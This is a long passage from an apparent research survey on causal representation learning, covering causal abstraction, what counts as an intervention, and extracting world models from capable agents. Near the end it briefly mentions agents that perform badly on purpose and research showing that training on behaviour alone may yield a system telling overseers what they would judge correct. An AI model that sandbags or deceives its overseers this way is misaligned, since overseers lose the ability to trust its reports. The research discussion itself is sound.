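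On Dong's account, an intervention is well defined for a given study if the effect of interest is determinate enough and the intervention can identify it without much ambiguity, so total cholesterol might still be usable as a cause in a study of some other health outcome. Dong therefore treats the choice of variables as a practical question of whether to use a variable as a cause in a certain type of study. If this is right, a learner cannot work out from readings alone how finely to describe a system, because that also depends on which outcomes and actions matter to its users.

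### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

Research on causal abstraction tries to state exactly when a coarse description is good enough. It starts with a detailed model of X, a coarse model of Y, and two maps. The map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, as when it adds LDL and HDL. The map ω pairs each detailed intervention d with a coarse one. In a standard version, the models agree if, for every detailed intervention under consideration,

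τ(X after d) has the same distribution as (Y after ω(d))

Intervening on the details and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as summarizing first and then performing the coarse intervention. Total cholesterol fails this test. Setting (LDL, HDL) to (1, 0) or to (0, 1) sets the total to 1 in both cases, but the expected scores are 2 and −1, and a coarse model can have only one expected score for that total. If the score were 2·LDL + 2·HDL + e, both interventions would give an expected score of 2, and the total would be a good variable. A summary works when the outcome depends on the details only through the summary. It can also work when the permitted interventions are restricted, for example to diets that raise both components equally.

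People can still misuse a coarse model that passes the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a number drawn at random from 1 to 4, which the coarse model describes by two binary digits (00, 01, 10 or 11). The digits are independent, and setting the number to 1 corresponds to setting both digits to 0, so the models agree. But someone who sees only that the second digit is now always 0 may think the action set that digit alone. The coarse model then predicts that the first digit will be 0 half the time, but it is always 0.

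Avoiding the mistake requires knowing which intervention the action performed in the detailed model. The same question then arises for that model, and answering it seems to require a still more detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues call this an infinite regress. It stops in artificial neural networks, because engineers have built them as causal models and it is clear what setting a neuron's activation means. The researchers regard this as the exception, and in most applications they see no level at which the ambiguity disappears.

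### Which actions count as interventions

The difficulty also arises with variables that are not coarse. Jørgensen and colleagues open with a dialogue about two quantities that have the same variances and covariance as the heater setting and the room temperature. Translated to the room, one person believes that the heater warms the room and predicts that holding the temperature at 5 will leave the setting with its mean of 0 and variance of 1. The other person tries it and finds the temperature at 5, but the setting at 1 every time. The first replies that the setting has changed too, so this was not an intervention on the temperature alone. On another attempt, the setting keeps its usual distribution, and the first person declares the prediction confirmed.

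Someone who believed in the reversed arrow could argue the same way. The reversed model predicts that the setting will have a mean of 2.5 when the temperature is held at 5. If the mean stays at 0, that person can say the experimenter must have interfered with the dial.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an interpretation as a rule for which real actions count as which interventions in a model. A model is interventionally valid under an interpretation if its predictions are right for every action that counts. Under the rule in the dialogue, an action counts only if it changes the intended mechanisms as specified and leaves the others as the model describes them. Every model that fits the passive data is then valid, so no experiment can show such a model to be false.

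This circularity is hard to avoid. Four requirements for an interpretation all look reasonable:

- If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
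- An action that creates dependencies the causal graph excludes does not count as an intervention.

Any interpretation that meets all four requirements is circular for actions that change the distribution. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. By the last requirement, its result is compatible with the graph, so some intervention d* in the model, perhaps a complicated one that changes every mechanism, reproduces that result exactly. We can add d* to the interventions the model covers without affecting the status of d. The action then also counts as d*, so d and d* must predict the same result, and the prediction for d was bound to be right.

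To make a model falsifiable, its users have to give up at least one requirement. They can insist on perfect interventions, so that any result only a soft intervention could explain counts against the model. Or they can treat any action that gives a variable the intended new distribution as an intervention on that variable alone. This second rule refutes the cholesterol model, because the drug that lowers LDL shifts total cholesterol by the intended amount but the model predicts the wrong heart disease score. The experimenter does not need to know that total cholesterol has components. But the rule is so harsh that, in the dialogue, it would have refuted the correct model at the first attempt, when the dial moved as well.

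A milder rule counts only the simplest way of performing an intervention. Under this rule, volunteers who start smoking for a study and also take up vigorous exercise to protect their hearts don't count, because they have done more than start smoking. People still have to define "simplest", and whether the model is valid can depend on their definition. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine three positions on the left, two of which give a reward, and a model that predicts a two-thirds chance of reward for going left. The model is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of these positions at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest one, which gives no reward.

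These problems remain even when causal representation learning succeeds. In another of their examples, A causes B and the two have a correlation of 0.5. A learner has ordinary data and data from two perfect interventions, one that raises the mean of A to 1 and one that cuts B off from A and sets B's mean to 1. By the theorem of Squires and colleagues, this is enough to recover the model up to scale. A new action then gives both variables a mean of 1 and preserves their correlation. A user who mistakes it for an intervention on A wrongly expects B to have a mean of 0.5. Identifiability depends on the recorded experiments, but a guarantee about future actions needs assumptions about everything people might do.

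Established sciences have protocols and conventions that settle many such cases, but Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that newer fields have them. For example, developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or on a written set of principles. Researchers have no shared understanding of whether these are two ways of performing the same intervention.

They also do not believe that a system has one true causal representation. By their definition, a representation is causal if some model of it is valid under the chosen interpretation. This definition is too weak, because a representation that returns 0 for every reading trivially satisfies it. Users therefore have to specify other requirements, such as that the representation should keep most of the information or that people should be able to act on every variable.

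### Recovered coordinates as measurements

Yao and colleagues, who devised the T-MEX test, treat learned coordinates as measurements of the causal variables, much as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature. They call a set of measurements causally valid for a particular calculation if using them in place of the true variables leaves the answer unchanged. Whether a coordinate is good enough therefore depends on its role in the calculation.

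If a method recovers the room temperature as its cube, the estimated size of the heater's effect will be wrong. The same distortion of the outdoor temperature can be harmless. If the occupant turns up the heater before cold fronts, an analyst has to compare evenings with the same outdoor temperature to find the heater's effect. Evenings with the same cube also have the same temperature, so the analyst can compare those instead. The distortion causes problems only if the analyst adjusts for the cube linearly. Several such background variables can also stay mixed together, as long as the mixture is invertible.

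If the treatment or outcome is a latent variable, estimating the average effect generally requires measuring that variable directly. In the ant experiment, people did this by labelling video frames as grooming or not. Alternatively, the analyst can ask a question that doesn't depend on the variable's scale, such as how much information one variable carries about another.

Yao and colleagues consider the underlying causal model true if it agrees with randomized experiments. Anyone who applies this standard still has to say which interventions the experiments performed.

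A learned coordinate can measure a latent variable perfectly even if nobody knows what that variable represents. Moran and Aragam therefore distinguish identifiability from interpretability. Their example is principal component analysis, which summarizes data by the directions in which it varies most. Its components are well defined but often mean nothing in particular. The mixing function can help people interpret a latent variable. If the variable affects a group of genes that are all involved in cell division, a biologist may reasonably connect it with cell division.

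Whether the variable corresponds to a meaningful concept is a further question, and Moran and Aragam see no formal definition of "meaningful" that could settle it. Even "size" may refer to the dimensions of an object, the length of a file or the number of people in a city. Methods therefore use labels, metadata or descriptions of the environments. In the gene-perturbation study by Zhang and colleagues, the laboratory supplied the gene names that served as the clues to what a latent variable meant.

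Kori and Russo see the same need in a robot's model of a red block and a blue block. Two models that store the blocks in opposite slots make the same predictions, as long as everything else is relabelled to match. For the robot to follow an instruction to push the red block, a person or some labelled data must establish which slot is which.

### Whether this is less work than writing the model

Choosing assumptions and collecting varied data is arguably still much less work than writing a model by hand. For ten variables, an expert would have to consider 45 pairs that might have an arrow between them and write ten mechanisms. For camera images, the expert would also have to describe how every situation appears in the pixels, which is hardly feasible by hand. Under the conditions of von Kügelgen and colleagues, 20 perfect interventions can replace all of this work. Varied data may also be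 easy to obtain. Moran and Aragam note that altered images are readily available and that simulators can easily generate more. A general assumption, such as a fixed mixing function, can also be used for both cells and cameras, unlike an equation for a heater.

This reply is largely right about the labour of writing equations, but it understates what the experiments require. To arrange a perfect intervention on each of ten variables, people need a way to act on each one separately, and they often have one because they already know roughly what the variables are. Mistakes are also harder to find. An engineer can inspect a wrong equation for a heater, but a model built on a wrong assumption about interventions may have the wrong variables and still fit the data perfectly. The approach saves the most effort in work like gene perturbation, where laboratories can run many experiments and know the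 target of each. It saves much less in an economy, where nobody can change one variable at a time.

The phrase "without hand specification" is therefore accurate for the equations and, with enough suitable experiments, for the graph. The table lists these learned parts alongside what people still supply.

| Item | Who supplies it | Can data refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | The user, or an estimate from the data | Partly; variables that never changed do not show up |
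| Level of detail | The user, partly through the choice of experiments | Yes, if someone tries two actions with the same coarse description and different effects |
| Environments and unchanged sensors | The experimenter | Sometimes; sensor drift can look like a real change |
| Form of the mixing and mechanisms | The designer of the method | Sometimes; a wrong form can fit perfectly |
| Training task and constraint weights | The designer of the method | Not directly; comparing choices usually requires known true variables |
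| Which actions count as which interventions | The user or experimenter | Only jointly with the model |
| Values of the latent variables | Learned | Yes, against direct measurements |
| Causal graph and mechanisms | Learned | Yes, by new experiments, once a non-circular interpretation is fixed |
| Names of the variables | The user, with labels or metadata | Yes, if there are labelled recordings |
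| Goal | The user | No |

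## Whether capable systems learn causal models without being built to

Much of this specification would be unnecessary if systems trained only to perform well also learned causal models. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its surroundings has learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings, whatever its architecture or training. A developer might therefore skip the sparse graphs and planned interventions, train a capable agent, and extract the causal model from it.

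This plan depends on three separate claims: that the system contains a causal model, that someone can extract it, and that people can read and check the extracted model.

### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

In Richens and Everitt's set-up, variables affect one another through a causal graph without loops. The agent sees some of them, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The decision does not change those variables, just as a forecast does not change the weather. The set-up also assumes that the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed, because otherwise the agent could decide well without learning that distribution.

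A shift is an intervention that fixes a variable or replaces its value with a function of that value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must respond with a good policy without further training. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

The numbers in a small example from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) also fit a simplified heated room. The heater is on or off, and the room is warm or cold. The room is cold 70% of the time when the heater is off and 10% of the time when it is on. The agent bets on "warm" or "cold" and receives a utility of 1 if it is right. An analyst who knows neither percentage wants to find both from the bets alone.

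The analyst tells the agent that, with probability q, somebody has held the heater off, and that otherwise a blower has made the room warm. If the room is cold 70% of the time with the heater off, the overall chance of a cold room is 0.7q. An optimal agent bets on "cold" as long as this is more than one half, so it switches to "warm" when q falls below 5/7. The analyst observes the switch and divides one half by 5/7 to recover the 70%. To test the heater held on, the analyst replaces the blower with an air conditioner that makes the room cold. The agent now switches at q = 5/9, which gives a 90% chance of a warm room with the heater on, and so a 10% chance of a cold one. Since 70% and 10% differ, the heater affects the temperature.

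Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all such shifts determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

Real agents are not optimal, and mistakes near the switching point add little regret. In the example, an agent with a regret of at most 0.05 may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the analyst's estimate may be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

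### What the theorem takes for granted

The analyst in the example knew from the start that there was a heater and a temperature, what values they could take, and how the utility depended on them. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm also requires as input which variables the decision directly affects. An analyst who had only the sensor readings x = f(z) could not even describe a shift to the agent. The theorem therefore concerns the graph and the mechanisms, and does not help find the variables.

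The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training produces robust agents. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data leave the causal model undetermined, no training method can produce an agent that meets the standard. For example, an agent trained only on ordinary evenings could not tell whether the heater affects the temperature or the temperature affects the heater, so its bets under the blower would be right only by luck or because of some further assumption. Richens and Everitt therefore present their theorem as a justification for causal representation learning. That seems right, although the theorem is equally compatible with training on extremely varied data without causal methods.

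The original theorem excludes decisions that change the world, which rules out most of robotics. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction, so their result covers, for example, an industrial robot that moves tools and transforms products. They also extend the result to sequences of decisions with partly hidden states. Finally, they identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and find the best policies for other agents in the same setting.

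### Competence at many goals

Agents may also have to pursue new goals in a world that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a world with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, in which the agent always sees the current state. Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another particular state. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals, and a goal may also offer a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

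|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Raising δ to 0.9 only triples it, so even an agent that often fails at very long goals must have learned a good deal about its world. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the bound at a depth of 101 is almost five times P, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

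The extraction procedure gives the agent goals that force a choice. In one version, described in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), the agent has to try an action ten times, but first it must press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to getting a certain result at most k times, and the right button to getting it more than k times. If the probability P of that result is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A competent agent therefore presses the right button for every k up to six and the left button from seven upwards. The analyst infers from this switch that P is about 0.7, without running any of the ten trials. Longer goals give a tighter bound because more attempts locate the point where the agent switches buttons more precisely.

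Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach on the next step without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities, so extracting a world model from a policy requires an agent with longer goals.

They tested the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents, because each one failed completely at some goals. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent kept its average failure rate low.

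The theorem is less surprising given the goals used in its proof, because being able to achieve them is already close to being able to predict. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) observes that these goals don't require the agent to move around the world intelligently, only to tell which of two events is more likely when it moves at random.

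The agent also doesn't need to know a full causal model. Richens and colleagues note that the transition probabilities are almost always compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between two state variables at the same moment, such as a heater setting and a temperature. The same plans work either way, so an agent can reach every goal without knowing the arrow's direction. They conclude that adapting to changed worlds requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Nayebi adds that the transition probabilities can be used to answer questions about interventions, provided that choosing an action counts as intervening, but not generally counterfactual questions.

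Nayebi's version of the theorem also covers agents that act partly at random and are competent only on average. When the odds are 70 to 30, betting the wrong way reduces the success rate by 57% from the achievable level, so an average loss of 5% on such bets allows wrong choices about 9% of the time. When the odds are even, both bets succeed equally often, so the agent's choice provides no information.

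### What an agent has to remember

If the agent cannot see the full state, recovery may fail altogether. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* gives the extreme case where every state looks the same. The best policy then doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can infer them from it. Nayebi proves a weaker result for hidden states. The agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tests it has to pass, but the transitions between the hidden states may remain undetermined.

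In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work out from experience which world they are in. For example, a robot might serve two buildings with identical control rooms, except that one has its heating dial wired backwards, so the robot has to turn the dial in opposite directions in the two buildings. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must have different memory contents in each when it reaches the dial. Suppose the agent always reaches the dial, discounting is negligible, the correct turn is better than the wrong one by 0.1, and the agent falls short of the optimum by at most 0.01. Then the distributions of its memory contents in the two buildings can overlap by at most 20%.

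This guarantee covers only differences that matter for a decision. If the buildings also differ in how fast they cool at night, but the robot should act the same way in both, its memory need not record that difference. Memory can also distinguish the buildings without being a world model. To decode what each action does, Yamin and colleagues must assume that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of additional goals, each of which tests a one-step prediction.

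### Good predictions without Newton's law

The theorems describe agents that already meet a demanding standard. Most networks learn by predicting data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what one such network had learned. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

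To see whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it further on small new tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that used these quantities should extrapolate well from a few examples, but after seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, this one predicted the others poorly. They then trained it to predict force on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that had been given the true state.

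They found a related pattern in networks trained on Othello. When they trained such a network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Predicting a legal next move requires only getting the set of legal moves right.

None of this contradicts Richens and Everitt, because the orbit model never had to handle changed gravity or choose between actions. The failure is also not a fixed limit of transformers. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of it to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear readout recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, which makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone gravity.

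Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used a simplified version of the task with continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to correct its own errors. What it then learned depended on how much of the past it could see. With 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the two most recent positions, the R² for force rose to about 0.999. The equation of motion suggests why. For a short time step Δt,

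next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse, so a network that sees only two positions needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The network that saw more positions represented force less precisely but made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy alone would have picked it.

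This experiment gives some support to both sides. A general-purpose network came to represent force without anyone naming it as a variable. But the representation became precise only after researchers imposed the assumption that the next position depends only on the last two. This is a general assumption about the form of the law, and causal representation learning relies on such assumptions too. It is unclear whether the network would predict correctly under a different law of gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues suggest that mechanistic models generalize better in such cases, but present this as speculation.

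Varied data can sometimes replace assumptions about structure. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) trained 1,240 models on recordings of several agents coordinating their movements, and mixed different amounts of random action into the experts' behaviour. More randomness made the models much more accurate when the agents later behaved in unfamiliar ways. When the models could observe the full state, a network without a causal graph did as well as one with a graph discovered from the same data. This is good evidence against building in a graph in that setting, but the models received the state variables rather than having to find them in images.

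Even in larger systems, good prediction does not guarantee a good representation of the world. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many architectures based on language models, predictive performance does not reflect the quality of the underlying representation. Ghosh and colleagues say that video models are prone to physically wrong results when agents change their behaviour, but they cite other researchers for this and did not test such models themselves.

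### Concepts inside language models

Identifiability theory partly supports the idea that language models learn causal models without being built to. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden discrete concepts, such as the topic or sentiment of a passage, generate its words. They prove that, under mild conditions, the representations learned by next-token prediction are approximately a linear transformation of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the preceding text. Unlike most theorems about images and sensors, theirs does not require the mapping from concepts to words to be invertible, so the text may leave some concepts uncertain.

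The linear ambiguity comes from how a language model calculates its predictions. Each possible next token gets a score h·w, where the vector h represents the context and w represents the token. For any invertible matrix A,

(Ah)·(A⁻ᵀw) = h·w

where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. Transforming both sets of vectors therefore leaves every score unchanged. A single coordinate may blend sentiment with topic, so that somebody who raises it to make a text more positive also pushes the text towards sport.

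This is linear recovery, which helps explain why linear probes work so well on language models but does not identify the causal graph between the concepts. Moreover, the network represents how likely each concept is given the text, which may differ from the facts the text describes.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the blend, but they rely on the extra assumption that concepts are sparse, which next-token prediction does not supply. Liu, Gong and colleagues propose using their theorem to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which suggests checking whether a feature follows the log-probability of a single known concept. Joshi and colleagues worry that different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations. The check would address this worry, but only for concepts that people have already labelled.

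Training on many tasks may reduce the ambiguity. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang et al., 2025) shows that networks trained this way can recover latent variables if they are biased towards functions of low degree, meaning functions that multiply few variables together. For example, a heater can be coded as +1 when on and −1 when off, and a window as +1 when open and −1 when closed. A network could store the heater's value and the product of the two values, instead of storing the window's value directly. It would then have to multiply its two stored numbers to answer any question about the window, whereas a network that stored the window's value would not. If enough tasks are simpler in the true variables, the bias towards low degree favours those variables. Recovery also depends on the network's architecture, so a good set of tasks is not enough.

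### Getting the model out and checking it

Extracting a model can require a very large number of goals, even when a theorem guarantees that the model exists. Nayebi calculates that the procedure of Richens and colleagues needs a number of goals proportional to the goal depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For goals of depth 50 in a world with 20 states and five actions, that product is 100,000. A world described by 30 on-off variables has over a billion states, so the squared term alone exceeds 10¹⁸. An analyst who knew which variables affect which could make the number manageable, but finding that out is part of the purpose of the extraction.

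The procedure does have advantages over probing a network's activations. It needs only the agent's choices, so it can be used on a system whose weights are private. It also needs no labelled examples. A probe is trained on such examples, so it may be unclear whether the world model is in the network or in the probe. But an agent may know its world well and still plan badly, so its choices may understate its knowledge. The theorem also would not cover an agent that performed badly on purpose.

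Simply asking a system what it knows may fail, for reasons that Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), including Richens and Everitt, explain in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, developers train a system to answer questions about weather reports. They can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but they have no measurements of sunshine. One system might learn to report its own best estimates, and another to give whatever answer the developers would judge correct. Both get perfect marks in training, but their answers about sunshine may differ. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system like the first, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still often produce honest systems, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a system's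 internal workings.

Whether people can read an extracted model depends largely on where its variables came from. Richens and Everitt's procedure returns a readable causal graph because people supplied and named the variables. The 20-state world yields 2,000 transition probabilities, which a computer can use for planning but which explain little to a person. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues could find force in their network because they knew to look for it. They suggest that a second program might search the representations for simple laws.

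A readable result doesn't prove that the system contains a coherent model. Vafa and colleagues extracted five short formulas for gravity from a network, each simple enough to compare with Newton's. The formulas disagreed with one another, and the network seemed not to have learned a single law that would produce them all.

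## Whether recovered causal structure makes behaviour more reliable

A causal model is worth the trouble only if a system that uses it behaves better than one that doesn't, whether people extracted the model from a capable agent or learned it with the methods described earlier. The usual argument that it will help has four premises:

- Systems fail when conditions change because they rely on associations that change.
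- Most of the mechanisms behind those associations stay the same.
- A model with the right variables and mechanisms can therefore predict the effects of actions nobody has tried.
- A planner that uses these predictions acts more dependably.

The argument also takes for granted that recovery has worked, which it did not in the light tunnel.

### Associations that change

The example of room temperature and unrecorded cold fronts shows how large the error can be. Suppose the heater setting in the log always matches the severity of the coming cold, each unit of heat warms the room by 1, and each unit of cold cools it by 2. For a setting of 1, a predictor trained on the log then predicts a room 1 unit colder than usual. But setting the heater to 1 on a randomly chosen evening warms the room by 1 unit on average, so the prediction is off by 2 units.

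Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove that hidden common causes create errors of this kind, which more passive data cannot remove. When they raised the strength of a hidden cause from 0 to 1 in a simulation, the mean squared error of a predictor trained on passive records rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. The size of the failure depends on how much the records leave out. In another test, the causal model's advantage fell from 0.254 to 0.132 as the recorded action revealed more about the hidden cause.

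Causal structure seems to improve reliability less often in ordinary forecasting than the argument suggests. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) examined 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the target, trained predictors in one domain and tested them in another. Predictors that used every available feature were more accurate than causal ones in all 16 tasks, in both the original domain and the new one. The drop in accuracy between domains was also no smaller for the causal predictors. Specialized causal methods did no better than standard predictors trained on the causal features. The conclusions held when the researchers checked for features they might have misclassified.

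Part of the explanation is that causal features can be stable without being very informative. Suppose we want to predict room temperature from the heater setting, which is a cause, and a noisy thermometer reading, which is an effect. Predicting from the setting alone gives an error variance of 1. If the thermometer's noise has variance 1/4, the best prediction is one fifth of the setting plus four fifths of the reading, with an error variance of 0.2. In a building where thermometers read s units too high, the mean squared error of this combined predictor becomes 0.2 + 0.64s², which stays below 1 until s reaches about 1.1. For smaller shifts, the combined predictor is still more accurate than the setting alone, even though it relies on an unstable association.

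This does not explain why the drop in accuracy was no smaller, since the causal predictor in the example loses no accuracy. In the real tasks, the target may have depended on its causes differently in the new domain, or the data may have lacked some of the causes. The new domain may also have contained more hard cases.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out when causal knowledge helps. A learner has plenty of data from one population, a few labelled examples from another, and a list of feature sets whose relation to the outcome may be the same in both. In their example, the outcome is skin cancer and the two populations differ in skin tone. One symptom shifts between the populations, and another may or may not. Predicting from only the causes of the disease is safe, but it ignores useful information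 from the second symptom if that symptom is stable.

For linear prediction, Kostin and colleagues prove that the learner can benefit from such a list if the candidates' errors in the new population differ by more than roughly 1/n, where n is the number of labelled examples from that population. With 100 examples, the errors must differ by around 0.01, whereas ordinary cross-validation may need a difference of around 0.1. Below the threshold, no method can reliably use the list, even with unlimited data from the first population. In favourable cases, getting within 0.01 of the best possible error with 20 features takes about 20 labelled examples instead of 2,000, ignoring constants.

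They also show that, in linear causal models, large changes in mechanisms produce large differences between the candidates. Causal knowledge therefore helps most when conditions change a lot, and the changes in Nastl and Hardt's tasks may have been too mild for it to matter. This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that causal features make forecasts more robust in general.

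The case for causal structure is stronger when the system acts. If somebody holds a match to the thermometer and the reading rises by 5 units, the predictor that uses both features raises its forecast of the room's temperature by 4, although the room has not changed. Nastl and Hardt tested forecasts, so their results do not count against causal models as guides to action. They also started from named features, so they did not test whether recovering variables from raw data helps.

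### What has to stay fixed

Yi and colleagues point out that two models can match on every recorded condition and still differ arbitrarily on a new one, unless some assumption relates the new condition to the old ones. One such assumption is that mechanisms persist. It implies that when two interventions have different targets, their combined effect on the log-density is the sum of their separate effects.

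The heated room shows how this works. Compared with ordinary evenings, controlling the dial changed the log-density by log 2 − (3/2)z1², and the blower changed it by z1²/2 − z1z2. The sum is

log 2 − z1² − z1z2

The sum is exactly right for an evening with both interventions, even if nobody has recorded one. But if the occupant notices the blower and turns the dial down, the blower has also changed the mechanism that determines the heater setting, and the sum is wrong.

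Yi and colleagues extend the idea to interventions that interact. Ten interventions have 1,024 possible combinations, counting the case of no intervention. If the changes in log-density involve no interactions beyond pairs, the 56 conditions with at most two interventions determine all the rest. Those 56 conditions contain no evidence about whether three interventions interact, so researchers have to assume that they don't or run more experiments.

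### Stronger actions than any on record

Predicting the effect of a stronger action than anyone has tried is harder than predicting a new combination. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, prove that it is possible under two main conditions. Their model is

z = Ma + v, x = f(z), y = ℓ(z) + u

where a is the action, M an unknown matrix, x the sensor readings and y the outcome of interest. The noise terms u and v may depend on each other, but not on the action. The function ℓ may be curved. The two conditions are that actions affect the latent variables linearly, apart from noise, and that the noise v can take any value.

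Suppose z = a + v, where v is standard normal, and y = z². The recorded actions a lie between −1 and 1, and we want the average outcome y for a = 3. Someone who looks only at actions and outcomes sees that the average outcome follows the curve a² + 1 between −1 and 1, but has no evidence about how the curve continues. However, z sometimes reaches 3 in these recordings because v is sometimes 2 or more, so someone who has recovered z can see how y depends on it there. Averaging (3 + v)² over v then gives the right answer, 10.

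If u and v are related, fitting y to z alone gives the wrong curve. The method therefore estimates v as the part of z that the action does not predict, then fits y as a function of z plus a separate function of v. Economists have long used this technique, called a control function, when they cannot observe a common cause.

The latent variables still have to be inferred from sensor data. Saengkyongam and colleagues train an autoencoder with a penalty that requires the average encoding to be a linear function of the action. They prove that an invertible encoder that meets this requirement recovers z up to a linear transformation and a shift. This weak recovery is enough for prediction. For example, if the encoder returns 2z + 1, the fitted effect of the action doubles and the fitted outcome curve compensates, so the prediction for a = 3 stays the same.

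In simulations with two, four and ten latent variables, the models were trained on actions between −1 and 1 in each dimension and tested on actions between −3 and −1. The method's errors were far lower than those of an ordinary neural network and about as low as those of a version given the true latent variables. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that having to learn the representation reduced accuracy only slightly. The ordinary network received the actions but not the sensor readings, so its higher errors don't show how a non-causal method with the same data would perform.

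Both conditions can fail in practice. Turning the dial from 2 to 3 adds no heat if the boiler is already at full power, so the effect of the dial is no longer linear. Noise that can take any value in principle may rarely take extreme ones. To observe z at 5 or above with an action of 1, v must be at least 4, which happens about once in 30,000 recordings. The theorem assumes unlimited data, but Saengkyongam and colleagues used 10,000 observations for these tests.

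### Correct variables with the wrong behaviour

Two earlier studies suggest that having the right variables is not enough. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero and colleagues (2021) left certain combinations of factors out of the training images, then asked autoencoders to reconstruct those combinations. The models managed only the easier cases, however well they had separated the factors, and giving the decoder the true factors did not help. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott and colleagues (2021) tested the opposite direction, predicting factors from images. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, some fully supervised. All the models struggled when a familiar factor took an unfamiliar value, such as a larger size than any in training.

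A decoder trained only on red squares and blue circles learns the mixing function only for those inputs. The data do not determine what it should draw for a red circle, even if it receives colour and shape as separate numbers. The identifiability theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the recordings cover the relevant region or, as Saengkyongam and colleagues do, by restricting the functions.

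One reply is that these studies tested disentangled factors, without causal mechanisms or actions. Another is that a planner can use latent states without generating images. This would avoid errors from the decoder that Montero and colleagues tested, but not errors from the encoder, because the planner still needs the encoder to infer the current situation from camera images. If the encoder represents an unusually large object incorrectly, even a correct mechanism will make a prediction for the wrong situation.

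### Adding a causal layer to existing world models

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, tested more directly whether causal structure improves predictions about interventions. They inserted a causal layer between the encoder and the next-state predictor in eight existing designs for latent world models. They first trained the ordinary model, then froze it and trained the causal layer, and finally adapted the predictor to the new layer.

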